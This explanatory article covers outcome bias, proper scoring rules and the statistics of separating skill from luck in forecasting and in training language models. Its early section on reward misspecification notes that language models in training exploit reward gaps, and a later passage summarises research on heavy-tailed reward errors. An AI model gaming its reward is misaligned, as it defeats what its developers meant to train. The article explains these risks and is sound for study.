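# Rewarding lucky outcomes: how scoring results instead of reasoning misdirects forecasters and AI systems

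## What does it mean to reward a lucky outcome?

Many institutions judge decisions by their results. Investment firms pay traders on profit, forecasting sites rank members by how well their forecasts matched what happened, and AI companies train language models partly on whether the final answer to a problem is correct. A result is usually easier to check than the reasoning behind it, and harder to dispute. But most results depend on luck as well as judgement, so institutions that reward good results will sometimes reward luck.

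Ann and Ben can each stake $100 on a gamble with a 30% chance of doubling the money and a 70% chance of losing it. Both know the odds. Ann accepts and wins $100, while Ben declines. The gamble loses $40 on average (0.3 × $100 − 0.7 × $100 = −$40), so ranking them by profit puts Ann first even though Ben made the better decision. That is the wrong order if the aim is to reward good decisions.

Suppose now that Ann and Ben work on a trading desk and bet the firm's money. The *reward signal* is the number that determines their pay or rank, for example the day's profit in dollars. For a machine, it is the number that drives training. An *outcome reward* is a reward signal computed only from the final result, such as profit or a mark for the correct answer to a sum. A *process reward* depends on a judgement of the reasoning steps. If a supervisor reads Ann's notes and marks her down for ignoring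 the odds, that mark is a process reward, and it would be the same whether she won or lost. A *policy* is the rule, learned or chosen, that an agent uses to select its actions, such as "accept only bets with better than even odds" or "accept everything".

*Reward misspecification* is a gap between the behaviour that earns the most reward and the behaviour the designer wants. For example, if the firm credits traders with their winnings but forgets to deduct their losses, the bad bet on average earns Ann 0.3 × $100 = $30 of credit and costs the firm $40. *Reward hacking* means exploiting such a gap to earn high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. A trader who notices the omission and takes every bet on offer is reward hacking. Language models in training do this too, sometimes after finding the exploit by accident. Ann's win in the original story was luck, and neither term applies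 to it, because the best policy under that reward is still to decline the bet.

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from rewards. It starts with a policy that gives each possible action some probability. After the program acts and receives a numerical reward, a training algorithm makes actions followed by high reward more probable and actions followed by low reward less probable. This cycle may repeat thousands or millions of times. The adjustment doesn't use the odds of the bet. Suppose each accepted bet raises the program's tendency to accept by one step after a win and lowers it by one step after a loss. A single win moves the tendency the wrong way, but with a 30% chance of winning, the average change per accepted bet is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 steps, so over many bets the program learns to decline.

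Sempere and Lawsen (2021) point out in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that rewards can change what people do without anyone planning it. Some people chase a score deliberately. Others rise to the top because they happen to behave in ways that score well, or they treat the score as feedback and learn from it. A firm that promotes people based on one day's profit could fill its senior positions with gamblers, even if none of them set out to win promotion by gambling.

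### Outcome bias

In psychology, *outcome bias* is the tendency to rate a decision by a result that has no bearing on its quality. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described decisions to subjects, including the odds and the result, and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one. In the first of their five experiments, 20 students read 15 medical cases. In one case, a man with chest pain has a bypass operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70 but kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students gave the physician's decision to operate an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, the gap was 0.70 points. It might have been larger if each student had seen only one version, since many said they remembered their earlier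 rating and repeated it.

The third experiment used money gambles much like Ann's. Baron and Hershey told 40 subjects that a fair roulette wheel settled every gamble and that the person choosing knew no more than the subjects did. Ratings ran from −30 to 30.

| Gamble taken | Option refused | Mean rating after a win | Mean rating after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of $300 | $200 for certain | 7.5 | −6.5 |
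| 20% chance of $300 | 25% chance of $200 | 12.6 | 5.2 |
| 50% chance of $200 | $100 for certain | 3.0 | −8.9 |
| 10% chance of $200 | $20 for certain | 2.1 | −4.2 |

The average gap was 9.9 points. None of these gambles is foolish, since each pays on average at least as much as the option refused. Yet for three of the four, the mean rating was favourable after a win and unfavourable after a loss. The gamble's outcome also affected ratings of people in Ben's position. Someone who took the certain $200 was rated 15.1 if the refused gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

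To check whether subjects simply took "a bad decision" to mean one that ended badly, Baron and Hershey questioned eight students after the first experiment. Seven said that outcomes should not count, yet all seven had shown the bias. In the fourth experiment, outcomes also had a modest effect on what subjects expected of the physicians in future. Subjects predicted each physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, and their predictions were 3.4 points higher after good outcomes, even though Baron and Hershey had dropped the ratings of anyone who thought outcomes relevant to that prediction.

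In the fifth experiment, each of 111 students imagined a classmate choosing a deck of cards for both of them, with $20 each if the card drawn was red. One deck was half red and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. After two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing; after two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less. The students gave the classmate more trust after the wins, even though switching after a win was the worse choice. Switching made more sense after a loss, because a black card is some evidence that the unknown deck is short of red.

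Professionals with a lot at stake may do something similar. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* tested professional basketball coaches for outcome bias and found that they change their strategy more often after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was narrow and so carried no information about how good the team was.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) replicated the bias in a much larger sample in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. They preregistered their analysis and gave the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient decided, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations. The original study found differences of 0.53 and 0.21 standard deviations, but Aiyer and colleagues warn against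 a direct comparison because the original subjects saw both outcomes and the replication used a single scenario. The size of the bias does seem to depend on the set-up. *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making* reports gaps of only 0.4 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, both for subjects who saw both outcomes and for subjects who saw one.

In the replication, only 44 participants said that the outcome should not count, and they showed the bias too (1.71 against 0.96). Most of the others thought it was right to take the outcome into account, which complicates the usual explanation that people show the bias despite knowing better.

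### When a result is fair evidence

There is a case for judging decisions by their results as a general habit. Baron and Hershey distinguish what only the decider knew from what the judge also knows, and they accept that a judge can learn something from the result about what only the decider knew. Their experiments ruled this out by giving the subjects all the information the decider had, but outside the laboratory judges often have less. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, writes about courts that must decide what a defendant should have foreseen, and argues that the result can be used in this way when the decider may have been in a position to know the risk and may now be unable or unwilling to reveal what he knew.

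Suppose Ann's manager cannot see the odds of her bet. He thinks it equally likely that she had good information and took a bet with a 70% chance of winning, or had none and took one with a 30% chance. After a win, the probability that she was well informed rises from 50% to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15) = 70%, so the manager is right to think better of her. But if only one trader in ten has good information, the same win raises the probability from 10% to about 21%, and she most likely just got lucky. If the manager knows that the odds were 30% and that she knew nothing more, the win should not change his opinion of her.

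Hershey and Baron made an argument of this kind in 1992. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, objected that it is a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent: good decisions tend to produce good results, this result is good, so the decision was good. That objection applies to someone who concludes outright that the decision was good, but not to the manager, who only shifts a probability, by an amount that depends on how common good information was to begin with.

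Bronfman, in *Rationality in Hindsight*, goes further and argues that a failed prediction is some evidence of bad reasoning even when the judge has all the evidence the predictor had. His example is a basketball fan who weighs salary, loyalty and the chance of a championship, expects a star player to stay with his home team, and then watches him leave. The fan knew what his evidence was but could not be certain what it supported. The player was more likely to leave if ideal reasoning from that evidence would have pointed to his leaving, so his departure is some evidence that the fan weighed things badly. The argument seems right for messy questions like this one. It applies little to a roulette wheel with stated odds, where nobody doubts what the evidence supports.

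A result is useful to a judge who lacks better information, but a judge who knows the odds and the reasoning should use those. A pure outcome reward gives the result full weight no matter what else is known. Whether this does harm depends on how luck affects the reward.

### Noise, distorted incentives and manipulation

Luck may be only noise that averages out over many bets. If Ann makes the same $100 bet ten times, she loses $400 on average and has about a 5% chance of being ahead. After a hundred bets, she is down $4,000 on average, and her chance of being ahead is roughly one in a hundred thousand. Each win still rewards a bad choice, but declining the bet has the highest expected profit, so rewarding profit favors the choice the firm wants on average. Luck can still hurt a firm that promotes Ann after the first day, and most real differences in skill are far smaller than $40 on a $100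 stake, so they take longer to show.

The payment scheme may instead make luck worth seeking. Suppose ten traders each have $100 of the firm's money, and the firm replaces pay for profit with a daily bonus for whoever finishes with the most, split equally in a tie. Each day, Ann takes the bet and the other nine decline it. She wins the whole bonus on 30% of days, and the others share it on the rest. Over 1,000 days she collects about 300 bonuses and each of her colleagues about 78, while her bets cost the firm about $40,000. More days would not correct this, because the bad bet now has the highest expected reward. If her colleagues copy her, nobody gains by going back to declining the bet, because a lone trader who declines wins only when all nine others lose, which happens on 4% of days.

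A bonus threshold or a faulty scoring formula can have the same effect. A firm that pays a bonus to every trader who ends the day with a gain pays nothing to one who declines to trade. Sempere and Lawsen prove that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, could give a forecaster a better expected score for reporting a probability far from the one she believed. Proper scoring rules avoid this fault because a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes.

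In these cases the gamble is fair and the results are recorded accurately. But the agent may also be able to influence the result or its measurement. Ann might bribe the dealer, or alter the ledger after a loss. Sempere and Lawsen note that on a forecasting site that scores people relative to one another, a forecaster could open many fake accounts, enter bad forecasts through them, and rise in the ranking without improving her own forecasts.

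Paying Ann her plain profit made declining the best choice earlier, but it doesn't protect against bribery. Suppose a $10 bribe, deducted from her profit, would raise her chance of winning from 30% to 90%. Bribing and betting would then earn her 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $100 − $10 = $70 on average, while declining would earn her nothing.

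## How do proper scoring rules make honest probabilities pay?

Paying Ann her profit gives her a reason to decline a bad bet, but the firm learns little from her choice about the odds she sees, because she would decline at both 30% and 49%. Suppose the firm instead asks her how likely a shipment is to arrive by Friday, and she believes the chance is 70%. The shipment will either arrive by then or not, and neither result will show whether 70% was right. The firm can still pay her based on the result, as long as the formula gives her the highest average pay when she reports her real belief.

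Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that scoring systems tempted weather forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to predict the weather. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a system that gave forecasters no reason to state anything but what they believed.

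A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Let p be the probability Ann believes, r the probability she reports, and x the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If S(r, x) is her reward, then her expected reward by her own lights is

S(r; p) = p × S(r, 1) + (1 − p) × S(r, 0).

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule *proper* if S(p; p) ≥ S(r; p) for every belief p and every report r, where S(r; p) is the expected reward for reporting r when you believe p. The rule is *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when r = p. The same definition applies to more than two outcomes, with the expected reward summed over all of them. If a rule produces a loss instead of a reward, the honest report must have the lowest expected loss.

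Strictly proper rules are the useful ones. If a firm pays Ann $10 whatever she reports, its rule is proper because she can't earn more by lying, but it gives her no financial reason to tell the truth.

### The Brier, linear and logarithmic rules

The *Brier loss* is the squared difference between the report and the outcome, (r − x)². Ann's expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

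The first term of the last expression depends only on what Ann believes, so her report doesn't affect it. The second term is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so the Brier loss is strictly proper. If Ann's belief is 0.7, her average loss is 0.21 when she reports 0.7, 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25 when she reports 0.5, and 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30 when she reports 1.0.

Honest reporting minimizes Ann's loss on average, but not on every question. If she reports 100%, she has a 70% chance of a smaller loss on this question than if she had been honest (0 instead of 0.09), and a 30% chance of a larger one (1 instead of 0.49).

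The *linear rule*, which is not proper, would pay Ann the probability she placed on whatever happened, r if the shipment arrives and 1 − r if it doesn't. Her expected reward is pr + (1 − p)(1 − r), which comes to 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58 if she honestly reports 0.7. If she reports 1.0, she expects 0.70. Anyone who believes an event is more likely than not does best under this rule by claiming to be certain of it. The firm would create the same incentive by charging her the unsquared distance between report and outcome, because that distance is one minus the linear reward. The mistake is easy to make, and in 1999 Wilson, Burrows and Lanzinger proposed a score that, as Gneiting and Raftery point out, resembles the linear rule and is not proper either.

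The *logarithmic rule* gives Ann a loss of −ln of the probability she gave to what happened, where ln is the natural logarithm. Her expected loss is −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope with respect to r is (1 − p)/(1 − r) − p/r, which is negative when r is below p, zero when r equals p, and positive when r is above it. Her expected loss is therefore lowest only when she reports honestly, so this rule is strictly proper too.

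| Ann's report (belief 0.7) | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic loss | Expected linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 1.39 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.70 |

The Brier and logarithmic rules both reward honest probabilities, but they penalize confident errors very differently. Brier loss can't exceed 1, so a forecaster who says 99.9% instead of 99% and turns out wrong adds less than 0.02 to her loss. Her logarithmic loss rises from 4.6 to 6.9, and if she had claimed certainty it would be infinite, which no later run of good forecasts could repair. The logarithmic rule may suit a firm for which false certainty is a disaster, but it lets one careless entry outweigh the rest of a forecaster's record.

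A common remedy is a floor, so that the rule treats any probability below a threshold such as 1% as equal to that threshold. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a language model to forecast events and note that the logarithmic rule with a floor is no longer exactly proper. With a 1% floor, someone who believes an event is 99.5% likely should report 100%, because her penalty if the event doesn't happen is 4.6 with either report, and her penalty if it does happen is slightly smaller with 100%.

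Proper scoring rules can also rank two wrong forecasts differently. If the right probability is 10%, the Brier loss favours a forecast of 1% over one of 20%, because 1% is slightly closer, while the logarithmic rule favours 20%. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) notes that strict properness identifies the ideal forecast but in general guarantees nothing about forecasts near it. Since hardly anyone has the ideal forecast, the choice of rule can affect who ranks higher.

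### Where proper rules come from

The logarithmic rule goes back at least to I. J. Good in 1952, as does the general idea of properness, though Gneiting and Raftery think the name came from Winkler and Murphy in 1968. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) explains that a forecaster's best report is the same under every proper rule. The statistician Leonard Savage, following Bruno de Finetti, saw in 1971 that one could therefore define a person's subjective probability as the number she would report under such a rule, without mentioning long-run frequencies.

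McCarthy in 1956 and Savage in 1971 also described what all proper rules have in common, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a more general version, which appeared in a journal in 2007. A rule is proper exactly when its payments come from a convex function, meaning a curve that never bends downward, and strictly proper when the curve has no straight stretches. (The theorem sets aside some irregular rules with infinite scores.)

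The negative of the Brier loss can serve as a reward. For a report of 0.7, the reward is −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it doesn't. Plotted against the true probability q, the expected reward for this report is a straight line that rises from −0.49 at q = 0 to −0.09 at q = 1. Every other report has its own straight line. Properness means that at each q, no line is higher than the one for the report q, so an honest forecaster always gets the highest expected reward. These highest values form a convex curve, because the upper edge of any collection of straight lines is convex. Each report's line touches the curve where q equals the report.

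The construction also works backwards. Draw any convex curve G between q = 0 and q = 1, and draw its tangent at the report r. Pay Ann the height of the tangent at the right-hand edge if the event happens, and its height at the left-hand edge if it doesn't:

S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) and S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r),

where G′(r) is the slope of the curve at r. For the Brier rule, G(q) = −q(1 − q). At 0.7 the height is −0.21 and the slope is 0.4, so the payments are −0.21 + 0.3 × 0.4 = −0.09 and −0.21 − 0.7 × 0.4 = −0.49, as before. The gap between the curve and the tangent is what a false report costs, and here it is (q − r)². The logarithmic rule has a curve that becomes vertical at both ends, which is where its unlimited losses come from.

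The linear rule fails this test because, at q = 0.7, the line for a report of 1.0 lies above the line for 0.7. A rule that gives a score of 1 when the outcome Ann called likelier happens, and 0 otherwise, passes. But its curve is a V with straight sides, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. At q = 0.7, Ann would average 0.70 for any report from 51% to 100%. Marking a language model's answers right or wrong has the same weakness.

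Bets can create the same incentive. Suppose the firm offers Ann a ticket that pays $1 if the shipment arrives. It draws the price at random between $0 and $1, and she must buy the ticket if the price is below the probability she reported. If she believes the probability is 70%, she wants to buy at any price below 70 cents and at none above it. If she reports 90%, she may have to pay 85 cents for something she thinks is worth 70. If she reports 50%, she misses the chance to buy at 60 cents. When she believes the probability is p and reports r, her expected profit is pr − r²/2, which equals p²/2 − (r − p)²/2, so she faces the same incentive as under the Brier loss at half the size. A 1989 theorem by Schervish, restated by Gneiting and Raftery, shows that proper rules in general amount to a mixture of such bets at different prices. The Brier loss weights all prices equally, while the logarithmic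 rule gives a price of 1 cent about 25 times the weight of a price of 50 cents.

### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

A forecaster can lose points because her probabilities don't match how often the events happen, because she can't tell likely events from unlikely ones, or because the events are hard to predict. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split an average Brier loss into these three parts. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a short derivation that compares the actual forecasts with two substitutes.

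Suppose a forecaster gives the chance of rain on each of 100 days, and it rains on 30 of them. She says 80% on 40 days, and it rains on 24 of those (60%). She says 20% on the other 60 days, and it rains on 6 (10%). Her average loss is 0.172.

Now replace each forecast with the frequency that went with it, so that 80% becomes 60% and 20% becomes 10%. The average loss falls to 0.150, and the difference of 0.022 is her *calibration error*. (Meteorologists call this term reliability.) Next, replace every forecast with the overall frequency of 30%. The loss is then 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210, which is the *uncertainty* of the events. The gap between 0.210 and 0.150 is her *resolution*, the credit she earns for sorting wetter days from drier ones. Putting the terms together,

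average Brier loss = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty = 0.022 − 0.060 + 0.210 = 0.172.

Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is easy to achieve on its own. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day has no calibration error, but he also has no resolution, because his forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. His average loss is 0.210. The woman in the example is badly calibrated and still beats him. Brier saw a similar pattern in 85 real rain forecasts. Rain was more frequent when the forecasts gave it a higher probability, but it fell on no more than half of the occasions that got 80% or above. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale.

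Bröcker proved that the average of any strictly proper score splits in the same way, with a different measure of distance in place of the square. Irreducible chance is only the part of the uncertainty term that no available information would remove. Some of the 0.210 may be there because forecasters lack a better radar. However well a forecaster reasons, her average score will include whatever penalty remains under the best possible forecast.

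### What properness assumes

The proof that honest probabilities minimize expected loss assumes a fixed set of questions. If Ann can choose her own questions, she can lower her loss by choosing easy ones. In a desert where it rains one day in fifty, a forecaster who always says 2% averages a loss of about 0.02 without knowing anything about that week's weather. Gneiting and Raftery say that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters faced exactly the same situations.

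Meteorologists often deal with this by reporting a *skill score*, the improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the greatest possible improvement. This adjustment can give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. Suppose the firm scores Ann's question as one minus the ratio of her Brier loss to that of a standard 30% forecast. The standard forecast loses 0.49 if the shipment arrives and 0.09 if it doesn't, so dividing by its loss makes Ann's errors count more than five times as much when the shipment is late. Her expected skill score is −0.76 if she reports her belief of 70%, and 0 if she copies the 30% forecast. Murphy found that the benefit of misreporting shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows, but it can be very large on a single question.

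The argument also assumes that forecasters want to maximise their expected score. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, stress that honesty maximises expected payment when forecasters are paid their scores, but that such payment is rare outside experimental laboratories. A prize for the highest rank creates a different incentive. Even with direct payment, the forecaster has to care about average pay and not about risk. Suppose Ann receives $1 minus her Brier loss and values money by its square root, so that a gain matters less to her than an equal loss. If she believes an event is 70% likely, she does best to report about 65%, because moving toward 50% narrows the gap between her possible payments. One remedy is to make the score her chance of winning a fixed prize, since she prefers a higher chance of winning whatever her attitude to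 risk.

Finally, the derivation holds p fixed while r varies. If a low forecast from Ann makes her manager phone the carrier and hurry the shipment, p depends on r and the proof no longer applies.

### How better information lowers the loss

These formulas don't take into account how Ann arrived at 70%. Her score would be the same whether she had studied the carrier's record or read a horoscope. A proper rule gives her a reason to report what she actually believes, whether or not that belief is sensible.

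The scoring rule does give her some reason to improve that belief. Suppose she can call the port before she answers. She thinks there is a 60% chance of hearing that the ship is on schedule, which would raise her probability to 90%, and a 40% chance of hearing about a delay, which would lower it to 40%. These average out to the 70% she started with. Her expected loss is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.15 if she calls, compared with 0.21 if she doesn't. The reduction of 0.06 equals the variance of her new belief, so a call that could not change her probability would not reduce her expected loss.

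This holds for strictly proper rules in general. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) proves that adding information improves the expected score of an ideal forecast whenever it changes the forecast. An ideal forecast follows correctly from the available information, so the theorem doesn't apply to someone who misreads what she learns from the port.

The saving may also be too small to matter. If the firm deducts $10 for each point of loss, the call is worth 60 cents to Ann, and she may not bother. The rule is still strictly proper, so she will honestly report the 70% she estimated without calling. The firm could multiply the stakes by a hundred, which would make the call worth $60 and keep honest reporting her best strategy.

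Ye and colleagues used this incentive to train a language model that searches an archive of news articles, reads some of them and reports probabilities. Its reward is essentially the Brier loss with the sign reversed. They show that the expected shortfall from the best possible forecast is the sum of an *information gap*, which comes from evidence the model failed to find, and a *reporting gap*, which comes from misjudging the evidence it did find. In tests on questions held out from training, their best version cut the average Brier loss from 0.731 to 0.626 (on a scale from 0 to 2 that adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome). By swapping the evidence and the model that read it, they found that training had improved both searching and reporting, even though no one graded the research itself.

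Two forecasters with different information are harder to compare. The 2018 paper *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* cites a finding by Patton that when neither forecaster knows everything the other knows, their ranking can depend on the scoring rule. Suppose half of all shipments arrive on time. One forecaster knows the answer to a third of the questions and says 50% on the rest. Another says 80% or 20% every time. Both are honest and perfectly calibrated. The first has the higher Brier loss (0.167 against 0.160) but the lower logarithmic loss (0.46 against 0.50), so which forecaster earns more depends on the rule the firm chooses.

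A proper scoring rule penalizes bad reasoning only through the results, as poor calibration or low resolution over many questions. On a single question, bad reasoning may go unpenalized. If Ann calls the port, hears about a delay and reports a 40% chance that a shipment will arrive by Friday, and it arrives on time, her Brier loss is 0.36, while a colleague who got 95% from a horoscope has a loss of 0.0025.

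## How many outcomes does it take to tell skill from luck?

On a single shipment, a forecaster who consults a horoscope can outscore one who phones the port. A proper scoring rule should put the better forecaster ahead eventually, but that can take hundreds or thousands of shipments.

Suppose each shipment has a 70% chance of arriving by Friday, whatever happens to the others. Ann reports 70% every time and Ben reports 80%. When a shipment arrives on time, Ann's Brier loss is 0.09 and Ben's is 0.04, so Ben does better by 0.05. When it is late, Ann's loss is 0.49 and Ben's is 0.64, so Ann does better by 0.15. Ben therefore has a 70% chance of beating Ann on any single shipment, even though her probabilities are exactly right.

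Over ten shipments, Ben finishes ahead if at least eight arrive on time, which happens about 38% of the time. Ann's average advantage is 0.3 × 0.15 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.01 per question. The standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is 0.20 × √0.21, or about 0.092. Averaging over n independent questions divides it by √n, which gives the *standard error* of the average gap. Ann's expected lead equals two standard errors when 0.01 = 2 × 0.092/√n, so n is about 340. Ben then has about a 2% chance of being ahead, compared with 11% after 100 questions.

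Even 340 questions are often too few. If a manager promotes Ann only once her actual lead reaches two standard errors, her lead will still be too small at question 340 about half the time.

More generally, if one forecaster is exactly right and the other is always off by d, the expected lead reaches two standard errors after 16p(1 − p)/d² questions, where p is the true probability. If Ben's error were 5 percentage points instead of 10, the firm would need about 1,340 questions, and at 2 points it would need 8,400. Small differences in skill are very hard to detect because the expected lead per question is d², which shrinks faster than the luck in the comparison, which is proportional to d.

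In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, but *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) derives a limit on the role of luck that doesn't require them. If two forecasters' reports typically differ by δ, the standard error of the gap between their average Brier losses over n questions is at most δ/√n. For reports that typically differ by 0.1 over 100 questions, the standard error is at most 0.01, so a gap above 0.02 is hard to put down to luck. MacKay won his mathematics department's forecasting tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002. He concluded that he had probably been lucky, and that the scores could place the leading players only to within three to five ranks.

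### Subtracting the luck that everyone shares

The figure of 340 assumes that Ann and Ben forecast the same shipments. If they forecast different ones with the same odds, the standard deviation of the difference would be 0.33 instead of 0.092, and each would need to forecast about 4,400 shipments. When they forecast the same shipment, a late arrival increases both their losses, so subtracting one loss from the other cancels much of the bad luck.

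In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), the economist Bengt Holmström explained which measurements should affect an agent's pay. His *informativeness principle* is that pay should depend on a measurement if and only if it adds information about the agent's choices to what the other measurements provide. Holmström's agent dislikes risk, so an employer who ties pay to pure luck has to compensate the agent for the risk and gets nothing in return. Ann's manager should therefore leave the result out of her pay if he can see the odds and her decision. Otherwise the result is useful, and so are her colleagues' results. Ann has no control over her colleagues' profits, but they help show how much of her profit came from the market.

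Suppose the market adds noise with a variance of 9 to every trader's monthly profit, and each trader's own luck adds a variance of 1. Ann's profit then has a noise variance of 10. Subtracting one colleague's profit removes the market noise but adds his luck, leaving a variance of 2. Subtracting the average profit of nine colleagues leaves about 1.1. But if the market's variance is only 0.5, subtracting one colleague's whole profit raises the noise variance from 1.5 to 2. The firm would do better to subtract a third of the colleague's profit.

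A firm can do the same with forecasts by paying Ann for how much lower her Brier loss is than a baseline forecaster's on the same question. This stays strictly proper as long as she can't affect the baseline, because the baseline's loss then adds the same amount to her score whatever she reports. (The skill score in the previous section divided by the baseline's loss, which is why it went wrong.) A baseline that always forecasts 50% removes no luck, because its loss is 0.25 whatever happens. But if the true chance is 70% and Ann reports it, a baseline of 60% halves the standard deviation of her score.

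### When the questions share a cause

A baseline can't remove luck that favours one forecaster's errors over another's. If all 340 shipments travel on the same ship, they all arrive on time or all arrive late, so Ben beats Ann with probability 0.7, just as he would on one question.

Weaker correlations between questions also greatly reduce how much information they provide. If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions provide as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.05, Ann's 340 questions are equivalent to about 19 independent ones, and adding more questions with the same correlation would never raise that number above 20.

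*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which extra questions make the ranking worse. Before a contest, someone secretly flips a fair coin. Every event then has a two-thirds chance of happening if the coin landed heads, or a one-third chance if it landed tails. The forecasters must submit all their probabilities before any event resolves, so an honest forecaster reports 50% for each one. The table gives the expected logarithmic loss per question.

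| Probability reported every time | Loss if heads | Loss if tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 1/3 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Averaged over both possible results of the coin toss, the honest forecaster has the lowest expected loss. Once the coin has landed, though, one of the two lopsided forecasters always has a lower expected loss, and with enough questions, one of them almost certainly wins. A national election can have the same effect as the coin, since its result affects hundreds of later questions about policy and the economy. A contestant who cared only about winning might gamble on the result deliberately, but the same thing can happen unintentionally. If a benchmark compares many language models with different political assumptions, the top one may rank first simply because it assumed the right winner. Paleka and colleagues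 suggest testing over several separate periods with different starting dates, so that the same election doesn't decide the results of all of them.

### Picking the best of many

A firm that picks the top scorer from 1,000 applicants also tends to pick someone who was lucky. Suppose the applicants' true skill follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the test adds independent normal luck of the same size. The highest score will be about 4.6 points above average. Skill and luck contribute equally to the spread of scores, so the best estimate of any applicant's skill is half as far from average as her score. The top scorer's skill is therefore about 2.3 points above average, and the other 2.3 points are luck.

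Luck's share of the winner's lead depends on how noisy the test is, not on the number of applicants. With ten applicants, the top score is about 2.2 points above average, and half of that is still luck. If luck has twice the standard deviation of skill, it accounts for four-fifths of the lead.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Even if each estimate is right on average, the estimate for the option that looks best will tend to be too high. They recommend moving every estimate toward the average before choosing, and moving the noisier ones further. Suppose one candidate scores 4 points above average on a short test where luck varies as much as skill. Her estimated skill is 2 points above average. Another candidate scores 3 points above average on a test long enough to cut the variance of luck to a hundredth of that. Her estimated skill is 2.97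 points above average, so the firm should hire her instead. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), treat the same effect as one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people select on it.

With normal noise, selection is still well worth doing. The most skilled of the 1,000 applicants is about 3.2 points above average, and the one the firm picks is about 2.3 points above. Heavy-tailed noise, in which enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore, can remove nearly all of this benefit. Suppose the luck in the test is always at least 1 point, exceeds 10 points for one applicant in 100, and exceeds 100 points for one in 10,000 (in general, it exceeds x points with probability 1/x²). The winner of 1,000 will typically have about 38 points of luck, far more than any difference in skill,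 and her true skill will be only about 0.1 points above average. Choosing from a million applicants would bring that below 0.01, because a larger pool produces larger errors.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al., 2024) proves a related result about training language models. Developers often add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its original behaviour. If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model can still earn an arbitrarily high reward at a small penalty while being no more useful than at the start. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, training does improve the model. The reward models examined in the paper looked light-tailed, so this failure is probably not the usual case. An average Brier loss is also fairly safe, because no single question can contribute more than 1. Trading profits have no such limit, and neither do scores from a faulty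 grader that occasionally gives huge ones.

### A tournament that the best forecasters never win

Large tournaments can favour mediocre forecasters even when the noise is well behaved. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated contests of 100 questions with true probabilities from 5% to 95%. Each contestant reported the true probability plus or minus their own error σ, with the sign chosen at random for each question. As expected, a perfect forecaster won 87% of one-on-one contests against a forecaster with an error of 0.1.

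Aldous then entered 300 contestants with errors spread evenly from 0 to 0.3. The winner most often ranked around 100th in true accuracy, and the very best forecasters never won.

The most accurate contestants report almost the same probabilities, so they get almost the same score. Less accurate contestants' scores vary more. Most do worse, but a few do better because their errors happen to be in the direction of what occurred. If each of 100 events is a coin flip, a perfect forecaster has a total loss of exactly 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected loss of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and has roughly a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. For someone who says 30% or 70% at random, the expected loss is 29 and the standard deviation is about 2. Aldous estimates that the winning score among 300 contestants would be around 23, which a perfect forecaster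 can't reach.

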